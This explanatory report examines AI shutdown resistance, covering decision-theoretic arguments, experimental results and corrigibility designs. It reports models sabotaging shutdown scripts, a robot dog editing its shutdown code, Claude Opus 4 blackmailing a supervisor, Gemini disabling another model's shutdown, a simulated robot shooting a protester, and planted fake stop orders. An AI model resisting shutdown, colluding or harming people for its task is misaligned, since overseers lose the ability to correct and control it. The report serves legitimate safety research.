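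An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button. The Second Theorem makes that unlikely for a useful agent. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer. It might find zero to five facts in either a short or a long run, which gives 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If it ranks a short run with three facts equally with a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. The theorem also assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, either preferring one or ranking them equally.

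The First Theorem assumes the agent loses nothing by tampering, but the Third Theorem allows for a loss. Suppose the fact-finder would rather have 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down at once and shutting down after a step in which it finds nothing. It will then give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second. A more patient agent will give up more. Thornley considers this a serious trade-off between making an agent patient and keeping it from resisting shutdown, because an agent that ignores the future isn't much use.

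*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, addresses the question Thornley leaves open, which is whether people can keep an agent's actual loss from tampering above the most it would accept. For the delivery robot, disabling the stop control would have to result in a loss of more than 0.3.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Thornley's theorems start from an agent's preferences. Turner and colleagues instead ask how many possible goals would favour staying on. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and consider an agent that always takes the best action for its rewards. Then they shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often each action is best.

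Suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in the depot, or in the street. The states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the other states has it in the remaining four. With ten possible end states, being off would have the highest reward in only a tenth of the orders. The theorems extend this counting to more complicated environments, in which an agent can keep moving between states. For most ways of assigning the rewards to states, an agent that maximises its average reward avoids a state it can never leave, and models usually represent shutdown as such a state.

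Turner and colleagues also define power, as the average value of what an agent could achieve from a state s across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward available from s, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t and γ is between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over the possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front rescales the total. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other place and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

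The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. Regardless of the game's original scoring, most ways of assigning rewards to its states make avoiding the ghosts the best strategy, because a dead player has only one state left.

The result applies to optimal behaviour in small, well-defined models. Turner and colleagues caution that trained policies are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) addresses the first limitation by extending the conclusion to a wide range of imperfect decision rules. The second remains, because engineers don't choose a robot's goal at random.

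Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops that point with two examples. The first is an agent that assigns its highest reward to shutting down. Shuffling its rewards produces other agents that would rather stay on, but this agent acts on its own rewards and shuts down. The second replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorem implies that most agents would go there. If they would, designers have an easy way to retire a dangerous machine. If they would treat Dreamland much like being off, the number of states is little help in predicting what a machine will do.

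Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the counting argument to training in 2023. In Thorstad's account, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed optimally in training. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or move on to unfamiliar states. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, then for each learned reward function that favours shutting down, swapping two rewards produces another that favours staying on. Adding enough states that the agent can keep returning to makes the probability of shutdown arbitrarily small.

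Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible because trained models, like people, apply earlier lessons to new cases, although models do so imperfectly. For example, a person who has never come across an unattended albino snake will still leave it alone, because earlier experience has taught them not to steal. The number of other things they could do with the snake hardly matters.

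He is right about that assumption. The patrol policy that followed the wall out through the gate shows that training can leave several goals possible, but it gives no reason to think they are equally likely. The counting results support a weaker claim, that a goal chosen without regard to stopping will usually give a machine reason to stay on. Nobody chose the delivery robot's score at random, but the claim still applies to it because the score includes nothing about stops.

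In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses standard decision theory to test the general thesis. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices it would tend to favour. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. According to Thorstad, he also finds that such agents may favour keeping their options open. These biases can conflict, since on a natural reading shutting down at once leaves little to chance, while staying on keeps more options open. When asked about a particular decision, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He also said that his results are most open to challenge over how he spreads probability across possible desires. A designer who knows the robot's actual goal can avoid this difficulty by scoring the robot's choices directly against that goal.

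### Robots with no representation of their stop

Most of the robots in this report could not have made the delivery robot's calculation. The patrol robot, for example, has no variable for the off switch in its controller or its route planner. Thornley accepts that the argument doesn't apply to such machines. His example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which has no information that people could shut it down and no way to prevent them from doing it.

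He replies that developers are building agents with a wider view of the world and giving them robot limbs, web access and text channels. A planner built on a language model can represent a shutdown as soon as somebody mentions one in its instructions. *Human Control* (2023) models a machine whose earlier actions may affect whether a person asks it to shut down, and which then decides whether to obey. The delivery robot could therefore avoid a stop by hiding a problem from its operator, without touching the receiver. In this model, the machine counts as shut down only if any agents it has created have also stopped.

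A robot might also learn to avoid stops without predicting them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong argue in a 2016 paper, cited in *The Law of Stop*, that a machine interrupted during training may learn to disable its stop button. Suppose a guard often halts the patrol robot beside the north fence, and each halt lowers its training score. The robot could learn by trial and error to keep away from the fence, even though nothing in its software represents the guard's intention.

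Some robots would hinder a stop by accident. The Navy vessel that had to keep 80 metres from every other object would also have kept away from a person coming to switch it off. This would not count as resistance, because the vessel would have avoided any passing boat in the same way.

The premise that a machine chooses actions by their expected effects is also doubtful for some robots, since a policy trained to copy human demonstrations may simply reproduce them. Omohundro argues that inconsistent choices waste resources, so he expects a self-improving system to remove such flaws and end up maximising expected value. In his example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. His argument is weak for a robot that can't rewrite its own software, though a copied policy could still include a demonstrator's habit of finishing the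 job.

### When a stop costs the goal little

A stop doesn't always prevent the outcome that a robot is pursuing. If the delivery robot's goal is that the parcel arrives, it makes no difference which robot carries it. Suppose a replacement would complete the delivery nine times in ten after a stop. Leaving the stop control alone now scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, more than the 0.95 for disabling it. If W is the value of the outcome when someone stops the robot, the condition for resisting becomes:

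p(V − W) > c

With the other numbers unchanged, the robot resists only if W is below about 0.83. If W were greater than V, the robot would have a reason to cause its own stop, which is the other half of Thornley's First Theorem. If the robot's score counts only its own deliveries, the replacement's work adds nothing to it, so W stays at zero.

Nathaniel Sharadin's paper *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions a more basic part of Bostrom's argument, which depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal. Sharadin doubts that existing accounts of promotion, including those based on probability, can support the argument's alarming conclusions. This problem matters less for the delivery robot, because its score specifies what promotes its goal.

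### Machines with more than one goal

People rarely pursue one goal at the expense of everything else. Thorstad writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Similarly, staying on may help a machine reach a goal, but the machine may still give more weight to what people want. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he therefore argues that defenders of instrumental convergence have to specify a machine's whole set of goals and how it balances them, not just show that staying on helps with one of them.

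Thorstad's main example is his dog, which picks up something disgusting in its mouth on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it if left alone, but prefers to obey when Thorstad asks it to drop it. Thorstad argues that Thornley's First Theorem covers only the preferences an agent has without such a request, because nobody in the model has asked the agent to shut down.

He then adds a step in which a person may request a shutdown before the agent acts. The request can be evidence of danger, since a person who wants the machine off may have seen one. Suppose the delivery robot learns from the request that continuing carries a 2% chance of injuring someone, which it scores as −50. Continuing is then worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02, so stopping, which is worth zero, is better. The request can also mean that tampering goes against a person's wishes. An agent that cares about those wishes will no longer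 be indifferent to whether it tampered, which violates one of Thornley's six assumptions.

The evidence helps only if the robot's score includes injuries and the robot infers that the request is about one. Many stop orders have other causes, such as an operator who needs the robot elsewhere. To obey those, the robot needs a score that also penalizes any action that tampers with its stop. Let a be the size of that penalty. The robot then resists only when pV > c + a, assuming again that a stopped delivery is worth nothing. In the original example, a must be at least 0.25 to prevent tampering.

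Thornley anticipated this remedy and thinks training could not guarantee it. The aversion might be too weak. If a is 0.4, the robot leaves its control alone when the delivery is worth 1. But for an urgent parcel worth 3, it would score 2.1 by leaving the control alone and 3 − 0.05 − 0.4 = 2.55 by disabling it, so it tampers. The aversion might also be too narrow. A robot trained not to block its button might still mislead the person about to press it, build a decoy or get another machine to block the button. Engineers can train against each trick they think of, but they can't yet confirm that the machine has learned the general rule.

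Thorstad replies that such specific training is necessary only if the machine would otherwise be disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always obey him but will not eat him, to argue that a machine may fall well short of doing everything people want without being that indifferent to them.

This reply works better against the conclusion Thorstad attacks than against the delivery robot's calculation. He asks whether the arguments show that it is hard to build a competent machine that will shut down when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparable. To refuse to shut down in that case, a machine would need goals that outweigh nearly everything people care about. A delivery robot would drive on for two streets to finish its delivery even if finishing scored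 only slightly higher than stopping. Thorstad expects critics of the catastrophe argument to accept that some current and future systems resist shutdown in some situations.

He also relies on how well language models understand moral instructions. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of how a robot will act, because in the tests described earlier, models that refused harmful requests in writing often carried them out when they controlled a robot.

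### When the argument holds for a robot

Tampering may also reduce the chance of a stop without removing it. If q is the chance that remains, the full condition for the robot to resist is:

(p − q)(V − W) > c + a

For many robots the left-hand side is zero, because nothing they can do affects the chance of a stop. This is the case when the operator has a switch on a separate circuit and the robot can't reach the switch, influence the person holding it or hide the reasons for using it. The left-hand side can also be positive but too small to matter. If turning its button towards a wall lowered the delivery robot's chance of being stopped from 0.3 to 0.28, the robot would gain 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 it would lose by doing so.

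The inequality predicts behaviour only if the robot's software makes some version of the comparison, or if training has produced a policy that acts as though it did. A route planner that compares only travel times doesn't make this comparison, even when tampering would raise the robot's chance of arriving. The prediction also depends on the robot's own estimates. A robot that wrongly calculates that it can't disable its stop will leave the stop alone, and one that overestimates the chance of being stopped may tamper when it has nothing to gain.

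A robot that plans with a language model can meet these conditions more easily than the other robots in this report. It can read that a shutdown is coming, compare ways to finish the task and, if it has access to its own control program, change how it responds to the stop signal. The values of W and a are harder to establish because they depend on what the model learned in training and how it interprets its instructions. If an engineer tells the robot to complete a patrol without saying whether a stop takes priority, both values could be close to zero.

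## What shutdown experiments have found

Several research teams have given language models a task and then announced a shutdown, without making clear whether an order to stop takes priority over the task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 such trials on thirteen models.

### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

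In each trial, a model solves simple maths problems by typing commands on a computer. One command fetches the next problem. Partway through, a message warns that using this command again will run a script that shuts down the model's machine. The model can use the command anyway and leave its task unfinished, or it can tamper with the script. A trial counts as resistance if the model prevents the shutdown.

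The first results appeared in 2025. When the models were not told to allow a shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it in 79 of 100 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three, according to Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally*. In his review, Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials in a larger series.

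When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5. Grok 4 was much less consistent. The table combines Thorstad's figures with the first and last rows from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Trials with resistance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing a shutdown | 92.6% |
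| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow it, with the instruction in the system prompt | 97% |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything, and it normally outranks the user's message. Placing the instruction there is a more likely cause of the rise to 97% than stricter wording, which is the explanation in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. The strictest wording cut the rate to 2% in Thorstad's figures, and Schlatter and colleagues found, to their surprise, that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt.

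Because there were so many trials, the 95% confidence interval for the 97% figure is narrow, from 96% to 98%, but it applies only to one model under one set of instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered Grok 4's resistance rate from 67% to 2%, so no single figure can describe how often a model resists shutdown in general.

Thorstad urges caution because the task involved no serious harm, it was the only task in the study, and he attributes the problem largely to Grok 4. The last point is somewhat too strong. In a replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of trials even with an instruction in its system prompt to allow the shutdown.

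### Google DeepMind's reply

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that the models had been unsure which of two orders took priority. They rebuilt the experiment from published transcripts and ran it with different instructions, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Under a stricter measure, Gemini complied only if its next action was to request another problem, which let the shutdown happen. Submitting its answers early or reading the script counted as a failure. Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 trials.

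| What Gemini was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| The next request will cause a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, after advance notice that it must comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini each also complied in all 500 trials. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

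Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in nine of 100 runs in the 2025 series by Schlatter's team, so the 7% in the first row doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93%. Many of the failures under the stricter measure were attempts to save its work, and some were attempts to comply. Gemini sometimes issued no command at all because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. The clarified instructions therefore included a direction to keep requesting problems, so the clearer priority may not be the only reason for the rise from 84% to 100%.

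Gemini's written reasoning supports the idea that it was trying to finish its task. When it failed to comply despite the advance notice, it wrote that it had to complete the task or at least keep its progress. In 89% of these failures, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge, compared with 33% under the original instructions. The robot experiments described earlier showed that such text is only weak evidence of how a model chose its action.

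The BlueDot replication used the original code and the more lenient measure. With the original instructions, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 trials (95% interval 8% to 22%). With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it didn't resist in any of another 100 trials. This result makes it less likely that the reply depended on a quirk of the rebuilt experiment, but 100 trials can't rule out a failure rate of up to 3%.

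Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the clarified instructions from Schlatter's team removed less of the resistance than the wording they wrote themselves. They don't claim that their wording would work in other settings. An operator writing instructions for a patrol robot would have no easy way to tell which version would work until the robot received a stop order.

### Survival or an unfinished task

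The researchers' positions are closer together than headlines about these experiments suggested. The title of the paper by Schlatter and colleagues gives incomplete tasks as the reason models resist shutdown, and Google DeepMind describes the two sets of results as largely consistent. The headlines suggested that models might be developing a "survival drive", a goal of staying on for its own sake.

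In Google DeepMind's experiments, models did not resist shutdown after finishing their task or when threatened with replacement. A model with a strong survival drive would be expected to resist in both cases. The models may still mildly prefer to stay on, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue that the models' behaviour depends too much on wording for these experiments to measure that preference.

Readers discussing *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what the obedience meant. One objected that a model may recognise that a shutdown would block its task and still give more weight to a clear instruction. In the delivery robot's calculation, this would increase the penalty for tampering but leave the gain unchanged. The reply was that developers can manage such reasoning as long as they choose a model's goals and can rank limits above those goals.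 The objector doubted that developers could foresee and forbid every unwanted action.

This disagreement is more about future models than these trials, since both sides would expect a clear enough instruction to work here. A harder test would train a goal into the model, so that the goal did not depend on its instructions. Both sides expected that resistance might be stronger in that case.

Another reader found the original behaviour odd even without clearer instructions, because someone who has agreed to let others take their pen during a maths quiz wouldn't normally hide it. A defender of the reply compared the experiment to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up a key will end the game early. Many players would treat this as part of the puzzle. That may explain what Gemini did, but a guard would still have a problem if a patrol robot mistook a real order for a puzzle.

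An unfinished task explains the results of some experiments by the AI company Anthropic less well. In one, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and read emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in about 84% of test cases, according to News Ghana. In a variant quoted in the LessWrong discussion, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement shared their goals. Anthropic thought the cause might be a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the scenario.

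Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a similar disagreement. Google DeepMind researchers found that sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal, and that businesses almost never write prompts that do. Dawn Song, whose team worked at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, said that her prompts did not stress the task either. In her team's tests, Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a good working history. These trials suggest that models can sabotage a shutdown without pressure to finish a task, though they can't demonstrate self-preservation because a different model was facing shutdown.

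### Stop requests with a signature

A model may also ignore a stop request because it doubts the request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a way to check. Their team includes Thornley, whose theorems about shutdown are described in the previous section.

The researchers took 150 recordings of software work, 50 each from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers working with AI). They inserted each of six kinds of stop request at ten sampled positions in every recording and asked seven models to respond, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests included a plain order to stop, a notice that the task had been cancelled and a warning that the computing budget was nearly used up.

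The check relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The model's instructions identify the trusted operator's key. When a stop request arrives, the model can stop, postpone, refuse or have a control program verify the signature. The program reports whether the signature is valid, but the model still has to decide whether to stop.

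Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Failures included postponing, refusing and continuing to work. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. These averages include some much higher rates. On SWE-chat, for example, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain orders to stop.

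Some models continued working even after the control program had confirmed the signature on the shutdown order. These cases made up 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. In total, they accounted for roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests. In one case, Kimi K3 verified who had sent a scheduled shutdown order, then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it.

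The models' explanations differed between the collections. Among all failures, verified or not, the model explained that it was putting the task first in 12% of cases on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 25.8% on SWE-chat. On Terminal-Bench, the most common explanation, at 38.6%, was that the request looked suspicious, though few of those responses used the signature check. Kimi treated one budget warning as a reason to apply its repair quickly. More than half of the SWE-bench failures came with no explanation. A separate model assigned these categories, and Biyani and colleagues caution that the labels don't establish motive.

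Some failures may be simple mistakes rather than attempts to continue. In 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop and didn't ask for more time, but chose the option to postpone. If a model controlling a robot did the same, the robot's control program would not receive the order to stop.

Only 17% of the failures on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench were explicit refusals or postponements. In most of the others, the model issued another command for its task. A monitor that only looks for refusals would miss most of the failures, so an operator has to check whether the work has stopped.

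Failure rates also depended on when the request arrived. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.6% in the first tenth of the recordings to 6.1% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer of the later requests suspicious. A test that sends every stop order at the start of a patrol could therefore overestimate one model's failure rate and underestimate another's.

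Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use. The tested models are therefore less likely to have changed their behaviour on SWE-chat because they recognised a test, although nobody knows whether they did recognise one.

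The experiment covers only part of shutdown resistance. It measures what a model does when it receives a stop request, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would appear fully compliant. The researchers also blocked the benchmark models' commands and did not check whether a model that chose to stop stayed stopped.

### Obeying a forged order

Models that readily obey stop requests can be vulnerable to fake ones. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files and database results that the models read while working. According to the requests, a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. No operator had sent them, so the correct response was to continue. In these runs, the models had no signature check to verify the requests.

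The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench, along with the rates at which models failed to obey ordinary requests with and without the check.

| Model | Failed to comply, with check | Failed to comply, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
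| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Gemini obeyed nearly all ordinary requests but also most of the planted ones. Qwen ignored every planted request and almost half of the ordinary ones. DeepSeek was the only model that failed on fewer than 10% of ordinary requests and stopped for fewer than 20% of planted ones. Some of the failures without the check may have been reasonable caution, because the model could not tell whose order it had received.

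Fable 5 improved the most on Terminal-Bench in relative terms, with its failure rate falling from 23% without the check to zero with it. The signature may not account for all of such improvements, because models with the check also received instructions naming a trusted operator and a reminder that they could verify each request. Either could have made them more willing to stop.

A robot that reads text through its camera might have the same weakness. Someone could hold up a sign claiming that the operator has ordered a halt, and a model that obeys such text would stop the robot wherever it was, even on a level crossing.

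### Tests with robots

Most of this evidence comes from software agents. A robot can see who is approaching its shutdown button and move around the room, so how software agents behave during a maths test at a command line is a poor guide to how often a robot would resist shutdown.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test from early 2026 by Palisade Research, which also ran the maths experiment. A language model had to patrol a room using a robot dog. It received images from the dog's camera and sent back movement commands. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" which, if pressed, would shut the robot down on the model's next action.

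When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the code that carried it out. It did this in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made this less common, but it still happened in some simulated trials. Palisade's summary does not name the model, so the result is hard to compare with the maths experiment, where rates varied widely between models.

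Ten trials are too few to estimate precisely how often the physical robot dog resists shutdown. It resisted in three of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The range for the simulated dog is roughly 42% to 62%, so the physical dog's true rate could be higher or lower. Measuring a rate near 30% to within five percentage points would take more than 300 trials.

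The dog's behaviour counts as shutdown resistance because the model responded to the button press by interfering with the shutdown. The model may have been trying to finish the patrol, or it may have taken the person at the button for an intruder, which would be a reasonable suspicion for a patrol robot. The trials, as Palisade Research describes them, don't distinguish either explanation from a drive to stay on.

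The dog could resist only because its shutdown ran through software that the model could change. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output has no effect until a surrounding program carries it out. The attempt would have failed if that program had blocked the model from editing the shutdown code, or if the dog had had an independent stop path.

Simulated robots can be a fair substitute for real ones in some tests. When Sun and colleagues gave models harmful instructions for a robot arm, six models that directed the position of its grippers refused in 18% of 612 physical trials and 19% of simulated ones. The results differed more for three models that controlled the joints directly, which refused in 41% of 252 physical trials but 31% of simulated ones. These trials tested refusal of a person's orders, so they don't show whether simulation also predicts resistance to a shutdown.

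Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, tested what models do when a person gets in the way of a task. Each model controlled a simulated robot that had to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. The protester had no authority over the robot, so the experiment did not test shutdown resistance, but an operator who walks up to a robot to switch it off can also block its way.

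## Designing machines that accept being stopped

The delivery robot's designers could penalize it for tampering with its stop control, but Thornley doubts this remedy. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues also consider penalties generally unsatisfactory. They think a machine that gains by deceiving its operators has reason to search for a deception the penalty doesn't cover, and that the search is dangerous even if it finds nothing. They compare the penalty to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, and prefer to build a machine that has no reason to resist in the first place.

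### Compensating the machine for a stop

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. If the AI would lose by being destroyed, it has reason to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, so that it expects the same score whether or not the explosives go off and therefore gains nothing by interfering with them. Engineers can do this without understanding the AI's original goal, but they must be able to edit the function.

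Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button. They first show that a fixed reward for shutting down can fail in either direction. If it is too low, the machine will pay to prevent a press. If it is too high, the machine will try to cause one, perhaps by doing damage until somebody reaches for the button. The compensation therefore has to depend on what the machine has done so far:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

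Here a is the machine's action before anyone decides whether to press the button, U_N is its score for normal work, U_S is its score for shutting down properly, and E is the expected value. If someone presses the button, the machine receives U_S + f(a). The first term of f(a) adds the score the machine would have expected without a stop, and the second subtracts the score it would expect from being stopped.

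The delivery robot scores 1 for a completed delivery. If a proper shutdown scores 0, the compensation for a stop is 1. Leaving the control alone then gives an expected score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1. Disabling the control lowers the score by 0.05 whether or not a stop comes, which gives 0.95, so the robot leaves the control alone. Once someone presses the control, the compensation no longer depends on what the robot does, so it gets its best score by shutting down properly.

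The same compensation removes any reason for the robot to keep its stop mechanism working. The robot could test its brakes before setting out, which would lower its utility by 0.01. If it skips the test, the brakes will fail when someone orders a stop, and U_S assigns that outcome a utility of −100.

| | Score without a stop | Score for the stop itself | Compensation | Total if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
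| Robot tests its brakes | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Robot skips the test | 1 | −100 | 101 | 1 |

The robot skips the test because the compensation rises by exactly as much as the failed stop lowers its score. Soares and colleagues prove that such a machine will not give up anything, however small, to preserve its ability to shut down. In their example, a machine that writes the control software for heavy construction equipment makes no effort to ensure that the equipment halts on command. If a designer added 0.02 to the robot's normal score for testing the brakes, the robot would test them, but it would still neglect any other part of the stop that the designer had forgotten.

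The compensation also gives a machine a reason to get itself stopped when things go badly. Soares and colleagues describe a machine that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the machine receives 10 as compensation after tails. A delivery robot with this flaw might get itself stopped whenever it was running late.

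Soares and colleagues suggest that the coin problem might be fixed by having the machine estimate what would have happened had nobody pressed the button, instead of what is likely given that nobody did. They consider the maintenance problem harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They say Armstrong's own version avoids the maintenance problem but makes a machine act as if it had false beliefs, which may lead it to take bad gambles.

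### Learning from interruptions

Even when a robot's score is right, training can teach it to avoid stops, as with the patrol robot and the north fence. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that scores 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets nothing. A trip outside therefore scores 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its operators care more about the boxes outside.

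Whether it learns this depends on the training rule. Many robots that learn from rewards keep an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. After each step, the software moves the estimate towards a target. Two well-known rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, use different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the robot takes next)

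Here r is the reward just received, and γ discounts later rewards as before. Stepping outside earns nothing by itself. The robot then either carries a box, which earns 1, or is stopped by a person, which earns 0. Ignoring γ and any rewards after that, Q-learning assigns the step outside a value of 1 because it uses the value of the best available action, carrying a box, even when a person prevents it. Sarsa averages the two outcomes and assigns the step a value of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting.

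Q-learning avoids the bias only if the stop temporarily replaces the robot's action without changing its observations or rewards. Sarsa needs to be changed so that, when a person interrupts the robot, the software calculates the target from an action the robot's own policy would have chosen, not from the halt. In the example, this action is carrying the box, so the value of the step outside returns to 1.

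The proof assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that keeps trying every action in all of them. A robot that people always stopped at the warehouse door would never learn what is beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the robot ignore some presses of the stop button at first, and fewer as training continues. On one of their schedules, the robot ignores a press with probability c ÷ ln t after t steps, where c is at most 1. If c is 1, the robot still ignores 7% of presses after a million steps. If c is 0.01, it ignores only 0.07%, but it takes much longer to explore the places where people stop it. A stop button that sometimes fails is acceptable in a simulation, but not on a heavy robot working near people.

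Orseau and Armstrong answer the claim that a very intelligent machine would resist shutdown mainly with a proof that even an ideal learner can be made safe to interrupt. This learner eventually acts optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run it, so the proof shows only that great learning ability doesn't by itself make a machine resist. They leave open whether every learning method can be made safe this way, including methods that adjust the policy directly. Developers mostly use such methods to train language models with rewards, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the models most likely to understand a stop order.

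A robot trained this way acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it doesn't prepare for a stop. If its operators shut it down at two o'clock every night, it won't put down its load a minute before, as it should. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

### Making the machine unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with an incentive to keep its off switch. The robot aims to do what is valuable for a person but is unsure how valuable an action would be. It can switch itself off, act at once without giving the person a chance to intervene, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

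Take a cleaning robot that might throw out a pile of papers. If the papers are rubbish, which it considers 60% likely, throwing them out is worth +4. If they are somebody's notes, it is worth −5. Switching off is worth 0. The robot compares:

Act at once: 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4

Wait for a person who always judges rightly: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

Waiting is better because the person prevents the bad outcome and allows the good one. The robot can therefore infer from a press of the switch that its action would have been a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

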